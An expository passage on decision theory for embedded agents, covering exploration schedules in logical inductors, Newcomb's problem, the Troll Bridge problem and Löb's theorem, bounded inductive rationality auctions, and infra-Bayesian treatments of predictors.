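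The agent could explore less often as it gains experience, but its exploration rate shouldn't fall too quickly. If it explored with probability 1/2ⁿ on day n, the probabilities would add up to 1, so it would explore only once on average, even if it ran forever. With probability 1/n, it would explore on average about 7.5 times in the first thousand days and 14.4 times in the first million, and the expected total would grow without limit.

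Even 1/n is too low for some sets of days. Suppose a rich trader bets only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent's chances of exploring on those days are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, …, which add up to 2, so the trader can expect to lose only twice. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017) solves this with Garrabrant's idea of giving every efficiently computable set of days its own share of exploration. Each set X has a weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. On the kth day in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. These chances add up to infinity within every infinite set that has a positive weight, while the overall chance of exploring on day n still falls to zero.

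Slow feedback can also stop the logical induction criterion from guaranteeing that an agent keeps exploring. If an agent that should explore with probability 1/n stopped exploring, a trader could normally exploit the market by selling shares in "the agent explores today" every day and never paying out. But *A difficulty with density zero exploration* (2018) explains that a trader that has to wait a long time for each result may build up unlimited debts in the meantime. To limit its risk, it has to trade only on widely spaced days, and the prices on those days may add up to a finite amount, in which case it can't exploit the market.

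### What exploration measures in Newcomb's problem

Exploration can also give an agent accurate information that leads it to the wrong policy. Garrabrant points out that an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it because it looks best than when the agent takes it because the exploration rule requires it. The two kinds of choice can take different amounts of time, and one may be more predictable. In the Troll Bridge problem, the reason for crossing determines whether the bridge is safe.

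The commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* who proposed random errors meant them only as a device for proofs, so the agent would never have to act at random. But Slepnev's objection, that the result depends on whether the agent's copies share its errors, still applies. Suppose the agent and the predictor's copy of it both choose two boxes, but each has a 1% chance of an error that replaces its choice with a fair coin toss. Each then chooses one box 0.5% of the time.

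Taking one box is worth 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000 if the errors are independent, and the full $1,000,000 if the agent and its copy share both the errors and the coin toss.

| | Taking one box | Taking two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Shared errors | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

An updateless agent is supposed to compare outcomes in which its copy acts as it does, and it can learn that comparison only from errors the two share. Independent errors change the agent's act but not its copy's, so from them the agent learns the effect of its own act alone, which is what a causal agent needs.

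Starting with the better policy doesn't help. If the agent and its copy both choose one box except for independent errors, the opaque box is full 99.5% of the time. Taking one box is then worth $995,000 and taking both is worth $996,000, so an agent that learns from its errors will switch to taking both. The predictor will learn to expect this, and the agent will end up with about $1,000.

Garrabrant describes the same decline in a Prisoner's Dilemma between a logical inductor agent and an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. With the payoffs given earlier, the agent gets 2 while both cooperate. When it explores by defecting, the opponent doesn't foresee this and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to predict defection, and both then get 1. The agent can't learn to cooperate again, because it gets 0 when it cooperates and the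 opponent defects.

The difficulty also arises outside markets. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates each action's reward from experience and favors the action with the highest estimate. They proved that such an agent can converge to a policy only if every action the policy chooses is optimal given that the agent follows the policy. Taking one box doesn't meet this condition if the predictor forecasts only the policy. The opaque box is full as long as the agent's policy is to take one box, so taking both on a particular occasion would pay $1,000 more.

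### A predictor that shares the agent's beliefs

Garrabrant tested whether an agent and a predictor with exactly the same information would make the same errors, using a predictor that uses the agent's own logical inductor. Each day, the agent takes the $5 or the $10 and also receives $100 multiplied by the probability that the inductor assigns to "the agent takes the $5 today". The agent therefore receives a large bonus when that probability is high.

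Suppose the agent explores on about 1% of days. If it usually takes the $5, the price is about 99 cents and the bonus is $99. If it usually takes the $10, the price is about 1 cent and the bonus is $1.

| The agent's habit | Payoff on days it takes the $5 | Payoff on days it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the $5 | $104 | $109 |
| Usually the $10 | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually takes the $5 earns an average of $104.05 a day, compared with $10.95 for one that usually takes the $10. Under either habit, though, the agent finds that it gets $5 more on days when it takes the $10. Exploring doesn't affect the bonus, because the market can't predict which days the agent will explore. The agent can also look up the day's price before it chooses, so it treats the bonus as a constant and eventually takes the $10 almost every time.

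If the predictor could foresee every exploration, the agent would learn the opposite habit. It would get $105 when it explored by taking the $5, because the predictor would expect this and pay the full bonus, but only $10 when it explored by taking the $10. In Garrabrant's other example, a more powerful predictor of this kind does not know a bit that the agent knows. The agent fails there for a different reason, because it has already updated on that bit.

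## Do the self-fulfilling arguments return when the agent uses probabilities?

An agent that explores learns what happens when it takes each action, but it can still conclude from a proof that an action is disastrous. Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem, which Demski describes in *Troll Bridge*, is an example. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll under it. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. The agent can instead wade through a stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion.

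### A bridge that depends on consistent logic

In the first version, the agent relies on proof. It gets 0 for staying off the bridge, 10 for crossing if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and −10 for crossing if it is inconsistent. The agent uses modal UDT, which searches for proofs of the highest payoff first to avoid acting on spurious proofs, and stays off the bridge if it finds no proof.

If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the bridge is safe. Yet Peano Arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10:

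1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent's code lets it cross only if it has a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. Either proof conflicts with the one in step 1, so it is provable that the agent doesn't cross.
4. Then "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" is also provable, because its first half is provably false. The agent searches for this statement first, so it is provable that the agent finds it and crosses.
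5. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. It is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable outright that crossing yields −10. The agent also proves that staying yields 0, so it stays. (Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which a commenter pointed out is not valid in general. The order above avoids this by dropping both suppositions first.)

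Demski finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would explode. He doesn't object to its refusal to cross, since a proof-based agent can't prove that its logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. Eisenstat had made the same complaint about the world described in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, a world with the same structure and payoffs of 10, 0 and 5. One might reasonably be unsure what the riskier action would lead to, but it is surprising for an account of counterfactuals to imply the less intuitive answer with certainty.

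Stronger axioms help only against a particular troll. An agent that adds the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" can prove that crossing yields 10, so it crosses. But if the troll instead checks whether the agent's enlarged system is consistent, the same argument applies and the agent doesn't cross.

One reader noted that the argument also depends on what the agent does when it finds no proof. If it crosses by default, step 2 fails. Demski replied that the troll could then treat crossing by default as another dumb reason, and the argument would work again.

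### When the agent can weigh the risk

An agent that compares expected utilities doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe, so it should be able to accept a small risk. Demski considers an agent that is certain of every theorem and follows three rules in order:

- If crossing has probability 0, cross.
- If staying has probability 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

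The first two rules are chicken rules. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first one. The agent's logic can then show the following:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of whatever is provable. If crossing has a positive probability, its expected utility is therefore −10. Staying is worth 0, so the third rule can't have led the agent to cross.
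3. The agent must have crossed because of the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

By Löb's theorem, it is again provable that crossing yields −10, so the agent becomes certain of this and stays. The reflection principle blocks a version of Löb's theorem about high probability, but not this argument, which uses the original theorem about proof and requires only that the agent be provably certain of whatever is provable.

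The size of the loss makes no difference. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in an explosion, crossing would be a good bet as long as the chance of gaining 10 was above about one in ten million, but the agent would still refuse. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), which considers such trolls as a way to keep an advanced AI system from taking certain actions, gives a similar example. The agent gains 1 from a safe crossing and loses 0.0001 in an explosion, and it doesn't cross even though it initially gives an explosion a probability of 0.0001.

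The agent's confidence in itself doesn't help, because the expected utility of crossing is an average over only the cases in which it crosses. Suppose the agent is 99.99% sure that the first rule will never take effect. Once it has proved that crossing yields −10, it believes that it crosses only in the remaining 0.01% of cases, and the bridge explodes in all of them. The agent that would go right only after a cosmic ray had damaged it had the same problem, but it started with an unfortunate belief about itself, whereas this agent has to adopt the belief because of a proof, whatever its prior.

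A commenter doubted that this applies to an agent that is uncertain about mathematics, since it could cross on a hunch that the bridge is 99% safe. Demski answered that a proof overrides a hunch. The agent only has to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one; it doesn't have to know every theorem. Another objection was that Löb's theorem may not apply to a limited proof search. Demski thinks Critch's version of the theorem for limited systems can answer this objection, but only with extra assumptions, because nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof.

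### Why experience doesn't settle the matter

Demski has the troll punish exploration too, since an agent that crosses at random isn't crossing because it's a good idea. The agent therefore can't learn that the bridge is safe by crossing at random now and then.

Demski sees exploration as closely related to the chicken rule, except that it uses an outside source of randomness instead of the agent's own proofs or probabilities. Exploration ensures that the agent has experience of every action, while the chicken rule ensures that it can reason consistently about them all.

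The argument for an exploring agent is almost the same. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing on a certain round yields −10, but crosses anyway. It can also prove that staying yields 0, so it didn't cross to maximize expected utility. It was either exploring or following the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases.

Demski finds the result for logical inductors even more frustrating. An agent that uses one may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time and apparently learning that crossing is safe. Then it finds the proof and stops crossing. But Demski doesn't give the derivation, and the result depends on how the inductor treats proved statements.

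All these versions depend on some form of the chicken rule, which protects an agent from the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem but exposes it to Troll Bridge. Demski thinks simply dropping the rule would be worse, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. Comparing proof lengths doesn't avoid this dilemma either. Eisenstat invented Troll Bridge as a counterexample to that approach. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* calls the approach's first version the "trolljecture".

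### Is the agent wrong to refuse?

Gurkenglas, who also proposed the small chance of error in the 5-and-10 problem, replied that the proof-based agent's reasoning sounds sane in plain English. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The bridge would therefore blow up, so the agent should not cross.

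Demski agreed that this reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but compared it to a mistake in chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by putting their queen in danger. But they reason that only poor players endanger their queen, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so they should avoid the move. Gurkenglas answered that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to be careful after making moves that look foolish.

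Demski conceded this point but maintained that the inference is crazy if the move looks foolish only because the player expects to play badly after making it. A proof-based agent arguably has an independent reason to stay, since it never crosses unless it can prove that crossing is safe. A probabilistic agent lacks that reason because it could cross as a calculated risk, so the probabilistic version is stronger evidence of a mistake.

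Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusion is right for an observer but wrong for the agent. On this view, an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion, but the agent should consider only what crossing would cause when it decides whether to cross.

This is close to a standard objection to evidential decision theory, the smoking lesion. In that story, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An evidential agent that enjoys smoking may still refuse to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. *Troll Bridge* matches the two cases point by point:

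| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | a lesion | inconsistent logic |
| Action it encourages | smoking | crossing |
| Harm it causes | cancer | an explosion |
| Why the agent refuses | smoking is evidence of the lesion | crossing would prove the logic inconsistent |

Demski argues that proof-based agents resemble evidential ones because both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows. The comparison supports the view that the agent reasons backward from its act to a cause it can't control. But some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept that the agent controls whether Peano Arithmetic is consistent here, so they consider the problem unfair. Demski's verdict on the proof-based version depends almost entirely on whether that view is reasonable. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against the usual smoking lesion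 and chess arguments, but says those defenses don't work against Troll Bridge.

The proof-based version of the problem is fair in the sense of Fallenstein's theorem, because its payoff depends only on the action and on whether Peano Arithmetic is consistent. This weakens the charge that this version is unfair. The probabilistic versions are not fair in this sense, because the troll reacts to the agent's reason for crossing. Demski's standard is that supporters of a decision theory should agree that the reasons the troll punishes are bad. It is doubtful that exploration counts as a bad reason, since designers include it on purpose.

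Demski also distinguishes Troll Bridge from problems that only punish an agent. Suppose an agent learns from rewards without using logic, and the troll punishes exploration. If the agent starts out expecting to cross safely, it crosses and keeps doing well, but if it starts out pessimistic, it may never learn that crossing is safe. If the troll instead punished any crossing that wasn't already justified by a record of safe crossings, no agent could build up such a record, and staying away would be sensible. In the real Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross whatever its prior, even though it seems that it could cross safely.

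A commenter proposed that the agent could avoid thinking about the proof by judging itself generally reasonable, crossing, and thinking no further. Demski objected that the agent needs a way to know when to stop thinking. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, before its beliefs became reliable.

The commenter also suggested letting the agent erase any harmful reasoning and return to an earlier state of belief. But suppose Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, and only if the agent has discovered this scheme. An agent that erases the discovery no longer knows which action to take, though Omega can still punish it.

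### An inductor that might keep crossing

A 2018 analysis of logical inductors reached a more optimistic conclusion. It used a version of the problem in which a safe crossing pays 1, staying pays 0.5, and crossing during exploration pays 0. However, if the inductor raises the price of a statement to $1 as soon as it is proved, the agent probably stops crossing.

The standard algorithm has a subtler weakness. It scales down a trader's orders if they could lose more than the trader's budget in any case the proofs so far haven't ruled out. Once a statement is proved, buying shares in it can't lose money in any of these cases, so the limit no longer applies to those purchases. A small trader can wait for the proof and then buy the largest number of shares it can name, which outweighs the orders of even a rich trader trying to steer the agent the other way. A proof that an outcome will happen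 can therefore make it happen, which is the step that arguments from Löb's theorem need.

This loophole also undermines the example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, where a rich trader keeps the agent taking the $5. If a proof appears that the $10 bill pays $10, a small trader can outbid the rich one and the agent takes the $10. But the loophole may be as harmful as it is helpful, because a suitable order of proofs could perhaps lead any given inductor to settle on either bill.

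The analysis closes the loophole by capping the number of shares a trader may trade according to its budget, even when a bet appears riskless. Some efficient traders can exploit the resulting market with rapidly growing bets, so it is not strictly a logical inductor, but it still has all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors.

The designer then adds a rich trader, the enforcer, which buys shares in a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. It would spend its whole budget before letting the price fall below 50.5 cents. As long as its money lasts, crossing has an expected value of at least 0.505, which is more than the value of staying, so the agent crosses whenever it isn't exploring.

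The enforcer should gain money over time, even if other traders try to ruin it by selling it these shares. A share pays $1 unless the agent was exploring when it crossed. If 1% of crossings are explorations, a seller receives 51 cents for each share and pays out an average of 99 cents.

This argument assumes that news of explosions doesn't tend to arrive before news of safe crossings. Otherwise, an early run of bad news could bankrupt the enforcer. The argument also relies on an unproved conjecture that someone who keeps playing a losing game against a much richer opponent will very probably never become as rich as that opponent. This conjecture is similar to known results about gambler's ruin.

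So the modified inductor appears to cross, but only because its designer gave a lot of money to a trader that favors crossing. This is still progress by the test in Demski's later *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), which an agent fails if it refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs. But Demski is wary of solutions that work by letting an agent's beliefs follow logic only loosely. Making beliefs follow logic more closely normally improves them, but here it would make the agent refuse to cross again, and no principle explains why this case should be an exception. The limit on trades is open to the same criticism.

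### Judging an action without relying on proofs about it

Demski's own proposal in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* keeps the agent certain of what it proves but changes how it chooses. The agent has two estimates for each action. One is the ordinary conditional expectation, which must respect proofs. The other is a counterfactual expectation, which the agent uses to choose and doesn't calculate from the first. The two should agree in reality, but they may differ when the agent reasons under a supposition.

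Suppose both estimates are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The argument against crossing then breaks down:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation of crossing falls to −10.
2. The counterfactual expectation can remain at 10, so the agent may cross because crossing looks best.
3. The troll has no dumb reason to punish, so the agent's logic can't show that the bridge blows up.

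Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and there is no proof that crossing is disastrous. Without that proof, the conditional expectation also stays at 10, so the two estimates never differ. The troll could punish any difference between them, but it would then punish everyone who doesn't decide as an evidential agent does. Evidential agents don't cross either, so nobody could cross safely.

A commenter was uneasy about an agent that would act against something it had proved, even within a supposition. Demski accepts that any solution must allow this, because an agent whose expectations always agree with what follows from an action is led to the refusal.

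The harder question is why the two estimates should match. Eisenstat once favored leaving the counterfactual estimates almost unconstrained, as long as they were correct about the actions the agent took. Demski argued that a bookmaker could exploit any agent whose two estimates differed, and Eisenstat came to agree.

An unconstrained agent can also fail to learn from experience. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the small box holds $1 and the large box may hold $10. An agent that takes only the large box and gets $10 may conclude that taking both would have paid $11. It can keep believing this however often it plays, because it never observes the result of the action it didn't take.

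Demski wants rules that make the two estimates converge with experience but still let them differ inside a supposition. One idea is to add a new kind of conditional bet to the inductor's market. Traders normally build such a bet from ordinary shares, so a proof that crossing is disastrous immediately changes its price. The new bet would be a single contract that refunds the stake if the agent doesn't cross, so a trader who relied on the proof would profit only if the agent really crossed and the bridge exploded. Demski admits that this sounds like "a huge hack" and has not worked out a complete theory.

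A commenter pointed out that separating the two estimates may not be enough. If the agent calculates its counterfactual expectations with some system X that resembles ordinary logic, a troll could blow up the bridge whenever X is inconsistent. The original argument would then work inside X. It would fail only if X lacked some feature of ordinary logic, and the commenter couldn't see which one.

Demski replied that X should be very weak, but conceded that an agent with the wrong starting beliefs could still fall for the argument. The proposal allows a rational agent to cross, but does not show that an agent that refuses is irrational.

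## Can an agent learn which choices pay without reasoning about itself?

Demski's proposal still requires an estimate of what every action would yield, including those the agent never takes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not require these estimates. Its agent faces a long series of decisions, and the theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes. The agent consults programs that recommend options and forecast their rewards, and it comes to follow the programs whose recommended options yield at least the forecast reward.

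One of their examples shows why they leave the other rewards undefined. One option pays 50 cents. The other pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents on this problem, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know its own choice, and therefore what both options pay. Whichever option it takes, the other would pay more, so it can't take the option it knows to be best. But the agent can never collect the $1, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. An agent that looks only at the rewards it has received finds the first option better and avoids the paradox.

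### Promises and tests

In each round t, the agent picks an option, states an estimate e of its reward, and then receives a reward r. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward h for that option in each round. The values e, r and h all lie between 0 and 1. The agent considers a fixed class of hypotheses, such as every program that runs within a certain time limit.

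The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate (h > e). It tests a hypothesis by taking the option the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of r − h over all its tests so far, so a record of zero means that it has delivered exactly what it promised. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** As the rounds go on, the average of e − r falls to zero or below.
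- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or its record in the rounds where the agent rejects it falls toward minus infinity.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is hard. An agent could meet the first by always taking the worst option and estimating its reward correctly, or the second by always estimating 1 and so never rejecting anything. Coverage raises the agent's estimate to the level of every promise that tests confirm, and the first condition requires the agent to receive the reward it estimates. Since one test can lower a record by at most 1, an agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis must also keep testing it.

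An agent that only compared the average rewards of different rules could prefer a worse rule if it tested them in different rounds. Suppose it chooses between 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds, and receives the number it picks. If it tests "take the larger number" only in odd rounds and "take the smaller number" only in even rounds, the better rule averages 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. Promises avoid this problem because each is about a particular round. In an even round, the better rule can promise 0.9, and the agent can't keep rejecting such promises without testing whether they are true.

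### A false promise in the 5-and-10 problem

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by building one around an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is lower. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and adopts the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up to infinity over time, although the total allowance paid to all hypotheses, averaged over rounds, shrinks to zero.

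Suppose this agent faces the 5-and-10 problem in every round, with dollars standing for fractions of some larger maximum reward. It has three hypotheses:

- "False five" recommends the $5 bill and promises $12. It starts with $20.
- "Honest five" recommends the $5 bill and promises $5. It starts with $7.
- "Honest ten" recommends the $10 bill and promises $10. It also starts with $7.

Leaving out the allowances, the first four rounds go as follows:

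| Round | False five bids | Honest five bids | Honest ten bids | Agent takes | Winner's new balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $5 | $7 | $5 | 20 − 12 + 5 = $13 |
| 2 | $12 | $5 | $7 | $5 | 13 − 12 + 5 = $6 |
| 3 | $6 | $5 | $7 | $10 | 7 − 7 + 10 = $10 |
| 4 | $6 | $5 | $10 | $10 | 10 − 10 + 10 = $10 |

False five loses $7 each time the agent believes it, and by round 3 it can no longer afford the winning bid. Its allowance eventually lifts its balance above $10, and it then wins one more round and drops back to $5. If the allowance is $1/n in round n, the round number must grow about 148-fold before false five saves another $5. The agent never stops testing false five, but it does so so rarely that its average reward approaches $10.

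In this auction, the belief that trapped the earlier agents, that the $10 bill pays nothing, has no influence. A hypothesis can bid only on the option it recommends, so one that expects nothing from the $10 can do no more than recommend the $5. In the logical inductor example, a wealthy trader could keep betting against the $10 without losing money because its bets were void. Here the winner always has to pay for its promise because the agent always acts on it.

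This doesn't depend on the auction. Suppose any agent that meets the criterion kept taking the $5 and estimating $5. It would reject honest ten each time, so the criterion would require honest ten's record to fall without limit. But the record stays at zero, because every test of honest ten pays exactly $10. Löb's theorem doesn't directly affect the choice, because a proof about what the agent will choose affects the agent only if some hypothesis turns it into a promise.

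### What the criterion guarantees

The same reasoning gives a general theorem. Suppose that in each round some option gives a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, and that a hypothesis in the agent's class can identify that option and compute L. Then, in the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of L. In the problem with the 50 cents and the $1, the agent therefore takes the 50 cents in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

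Another theorem covers mathematical facts that the agent can't compute. Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a sure reward x and a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, and that no program with its resources predicts these digits better than chance. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and predicts a reward of at least 0.49 gets about 0.5 per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. A hypothesis that recommends the sure reward and predicts x is always right. The agent's average reward must therefore be at least the larger of x and one half, which requires taking the digit when x is below one half and the sure reward when x is above. The agent comes to treat the digit as a fair coin without assigning a probability to any mathematical sentence, although it may choose badly for a long time first.

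The auction must have more computing time than the hypotheses, though only slightly more. If a hypothesis could run the agent, it could recommend whichever option the agent was not going to take and promise the maximum reward. The agent would keep rejecting the hypothesis without ever testing it. An agent that meets the criterion is therefore always too complex to be one of its own hypotheses, which is part of how the theory avoids the paradoxes.

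### Two such agents in a game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player who defects gets at least 1 whatever the other does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two of these agents play each other, each averages at least 1 in the long run. They also prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than 1, some pair of these agents settles arbitrarily close to it. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so two such agents can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round. Agents that learn by minimizing regret, by contrast, always end up defecting.

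In the proof, a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 3 does not undermine this cooperation, because the agents coordinate their tests. When one tests defection, the other defects in the same round, so the tester receives 1 instead of 3. In Garrabrant's version, the opponent did not foresee the agent's exploratory defections, and cooperation decayed.

The result is limited because its proof relies on designing both agents together. It shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but gives no reason to expect cooperation between agents with different designers. The criterion also permits a pair of agents that both defect in 99% of rounds and both cooperate in 1%, since each then gets an average payoff of 1.01.

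### Newcomb's problem and the cost of testing

If Newcomb's predictor is always right, a hypothesis that recommends one box and predicts $1,000,000 is correct at every test, while one that recommends both boxes and predicts $1,001,000 is always wrong because the agent receives only $1,000. The agent therefore learns to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their agents' choices generally agree with evidential decision theory.

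However, the forecast must also be right in the test rounds. The auction is deterministic, so a predictor that runs the agent's code can foresee every test. If the predictor knew only the agent's habits, it could not foresee the tests, and the agent might learn to take both boxes, as exploring agents do.

The usual standard in learning theory is low regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and what the best option in the same round would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because of another version of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 gives a reward of ¼ + p/2, and option 2 gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets ¾, but its regret is ¼, since option 2 would have given 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only ¼, the lowest expected reward possible in this problem.

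All the guarantees concern the long run. In a single decision, the agent's choice depends on the balances its designer gave the hypotheses, and in round 1 of the run above the agent took the $5 because of a false claim. The problem is worse for irreversible acts. If one option shuts the agent down for good, a hypothesis that promises a high reward for it may win the auction, and the agent has no later rounds in which to use what it learned. Under the criterion, only a record of failed tests can justify continuing to reject a promise, so an argument that a test would be disastrous doesn't count. The agent also aims only at the reward of the current round and ignores how its choice affects later ones.

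This short-sightedness is why the theory is not updateless. Suppose Omega repeatedly plays counterfactual mugging with the agent. After heads, refusing leaves the agent with $100 and paying leaves it with nothing, so the promise "refuse, and keep $100" always holds. The agent learns to refuse because the $10,000 arrives in other rounds. If each round instead let it choose a policy before the toss, it would learn to pay, since paying averages $5,050. But then the designer, rather than the theory, has made the problem updateless. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that a combinatorial auction could let the agent optimize across decisions, but they do not develop the idea.

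### Beliefs that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism starts from the same fact, that an agent can't fit among its own hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) set out the theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). A Bayesian learner normally assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the world completely. An agent that is part of the world can't rely on this, because the world includes the agent itself and perhaps other agents that are more complex. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy compared this difficulty to the self-referential paradoxes of logic. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe just one property of the world, such as "every other bit is 0", and leave the rest open.

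Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. In the simplest case it is a credal set, which Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* defines as a closed, convex set of distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its limits. If C is the set and U is utility, the agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

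min over μ in C of E(U | the agent follows π in μ)

Suppose the agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that pays $10 on heads is worth at least 0.4 × 10 = $4 on average, and a bet that pays $10 on tails is worth at least $3. The agent judges each bet by its lowest average payoff rather than its worst outcome, which is $0 for both, so it prefers the first bet to a sure $3.50. If the agent is unsure which of several ranges is right, it can give the ranges ordinary probabilities and average their worst cases.

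### Updating without abandoning the plan

Worst-case reasoning easily produces the kind of inconsistency that UDT is meant to avoid. Kosoy and Appel show this with two possible environments. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

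| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that lands | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, always saying "tails" is better. If the coin then lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately, saying "heads" gets 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gets 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both choices have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan of saying "tails".

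Kosoy and Appel fix this by having the agent record the expected utility it would have received had the coin landed tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Because heads had a probability of one half, the agent halves the rewards it receives after heads and adds them to the record. Saying "heads" then has a value of 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" has a value of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These values match the table, and the agent says "tails" as planned.

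The theory's recommendations are therefore updateless, even though the agent does update. The agent keeps taking into account the payoffs in branches it is no longer in, so its later choices agree with the policy it preferred at the start.

### A predictor as a set of environments

Unlike an ordinary environment, which responds to the agent's actions, Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel represent the predictor as a set of environments, one for each possible forecast. They add a rule, the "Nirvana trick", that gives the agent an infinite reward if it ever acts against the forecast.

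| | Environment that forecasts one box | Environment that forecasts both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | infinite |
| Agent takes both | infinite | $1,000 |

An infinite reward is never the worst case, so each policy's worst case is the environment that forecasts it correctly. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. Each cell describes an ordinary interaction between a policy and an environment, so the agent never has to suppose that a fixed function returns a value it doesn't return.

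Without the rule about contradicted forecasts, the worst case for either choice would be an empty opaque box, and the agent would take both boxes to get the $1,000. Like the causal graph in functional decision theory, the set has to specify how the forecast depends on the policy, and the agent doesn't derive this from the predictor's code. The agent can learn from repeated play that such a hypothesis fits, but only if its designer included the hypothesis.

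Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward with missing probability. A branch where the action contradicts the forecast is a logical contradiction, so its probability disappears and the remaining probabilities may add up to less than 1. Gelb measures losses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and takes the highest expected loss as the worst case. A missing branch adds no loss, so a contradicted forecast tends not to be the worst case.

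In counterfactual mugging, gaining $10,000 then counts as a loss of 0, losing $100 as a loss of 1, and breaking even as a loss of about 0.990.

| Policy | Forecast "pay" | Forecast "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

If the agent pays although the forecast was "refuse", the heads branch disappears and only the tails branch remains. The agent gets nothing there, for a loss of 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495. The worst case for an agent that pays is therefore the correct forecast, and paying is the better policy. Gelb also works through a blackmail problem like the earlier case of the scandal and the honest researcher, in which the agent refuses to pay, as UDT recommends.

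### A wrong forecast that the agent can't refute

The method fails in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem described earlier if the predictor is perfect. Suppose the agent's policy is to leave the small box when it sees that the large one is full. One environment in the set contains the wrong forecast, that the agent would take both, so the large box is empty. The agent never sees it full and so can't contradict the forecast. No infinite reward or missing probability rules this environment out, and it is the worst case.

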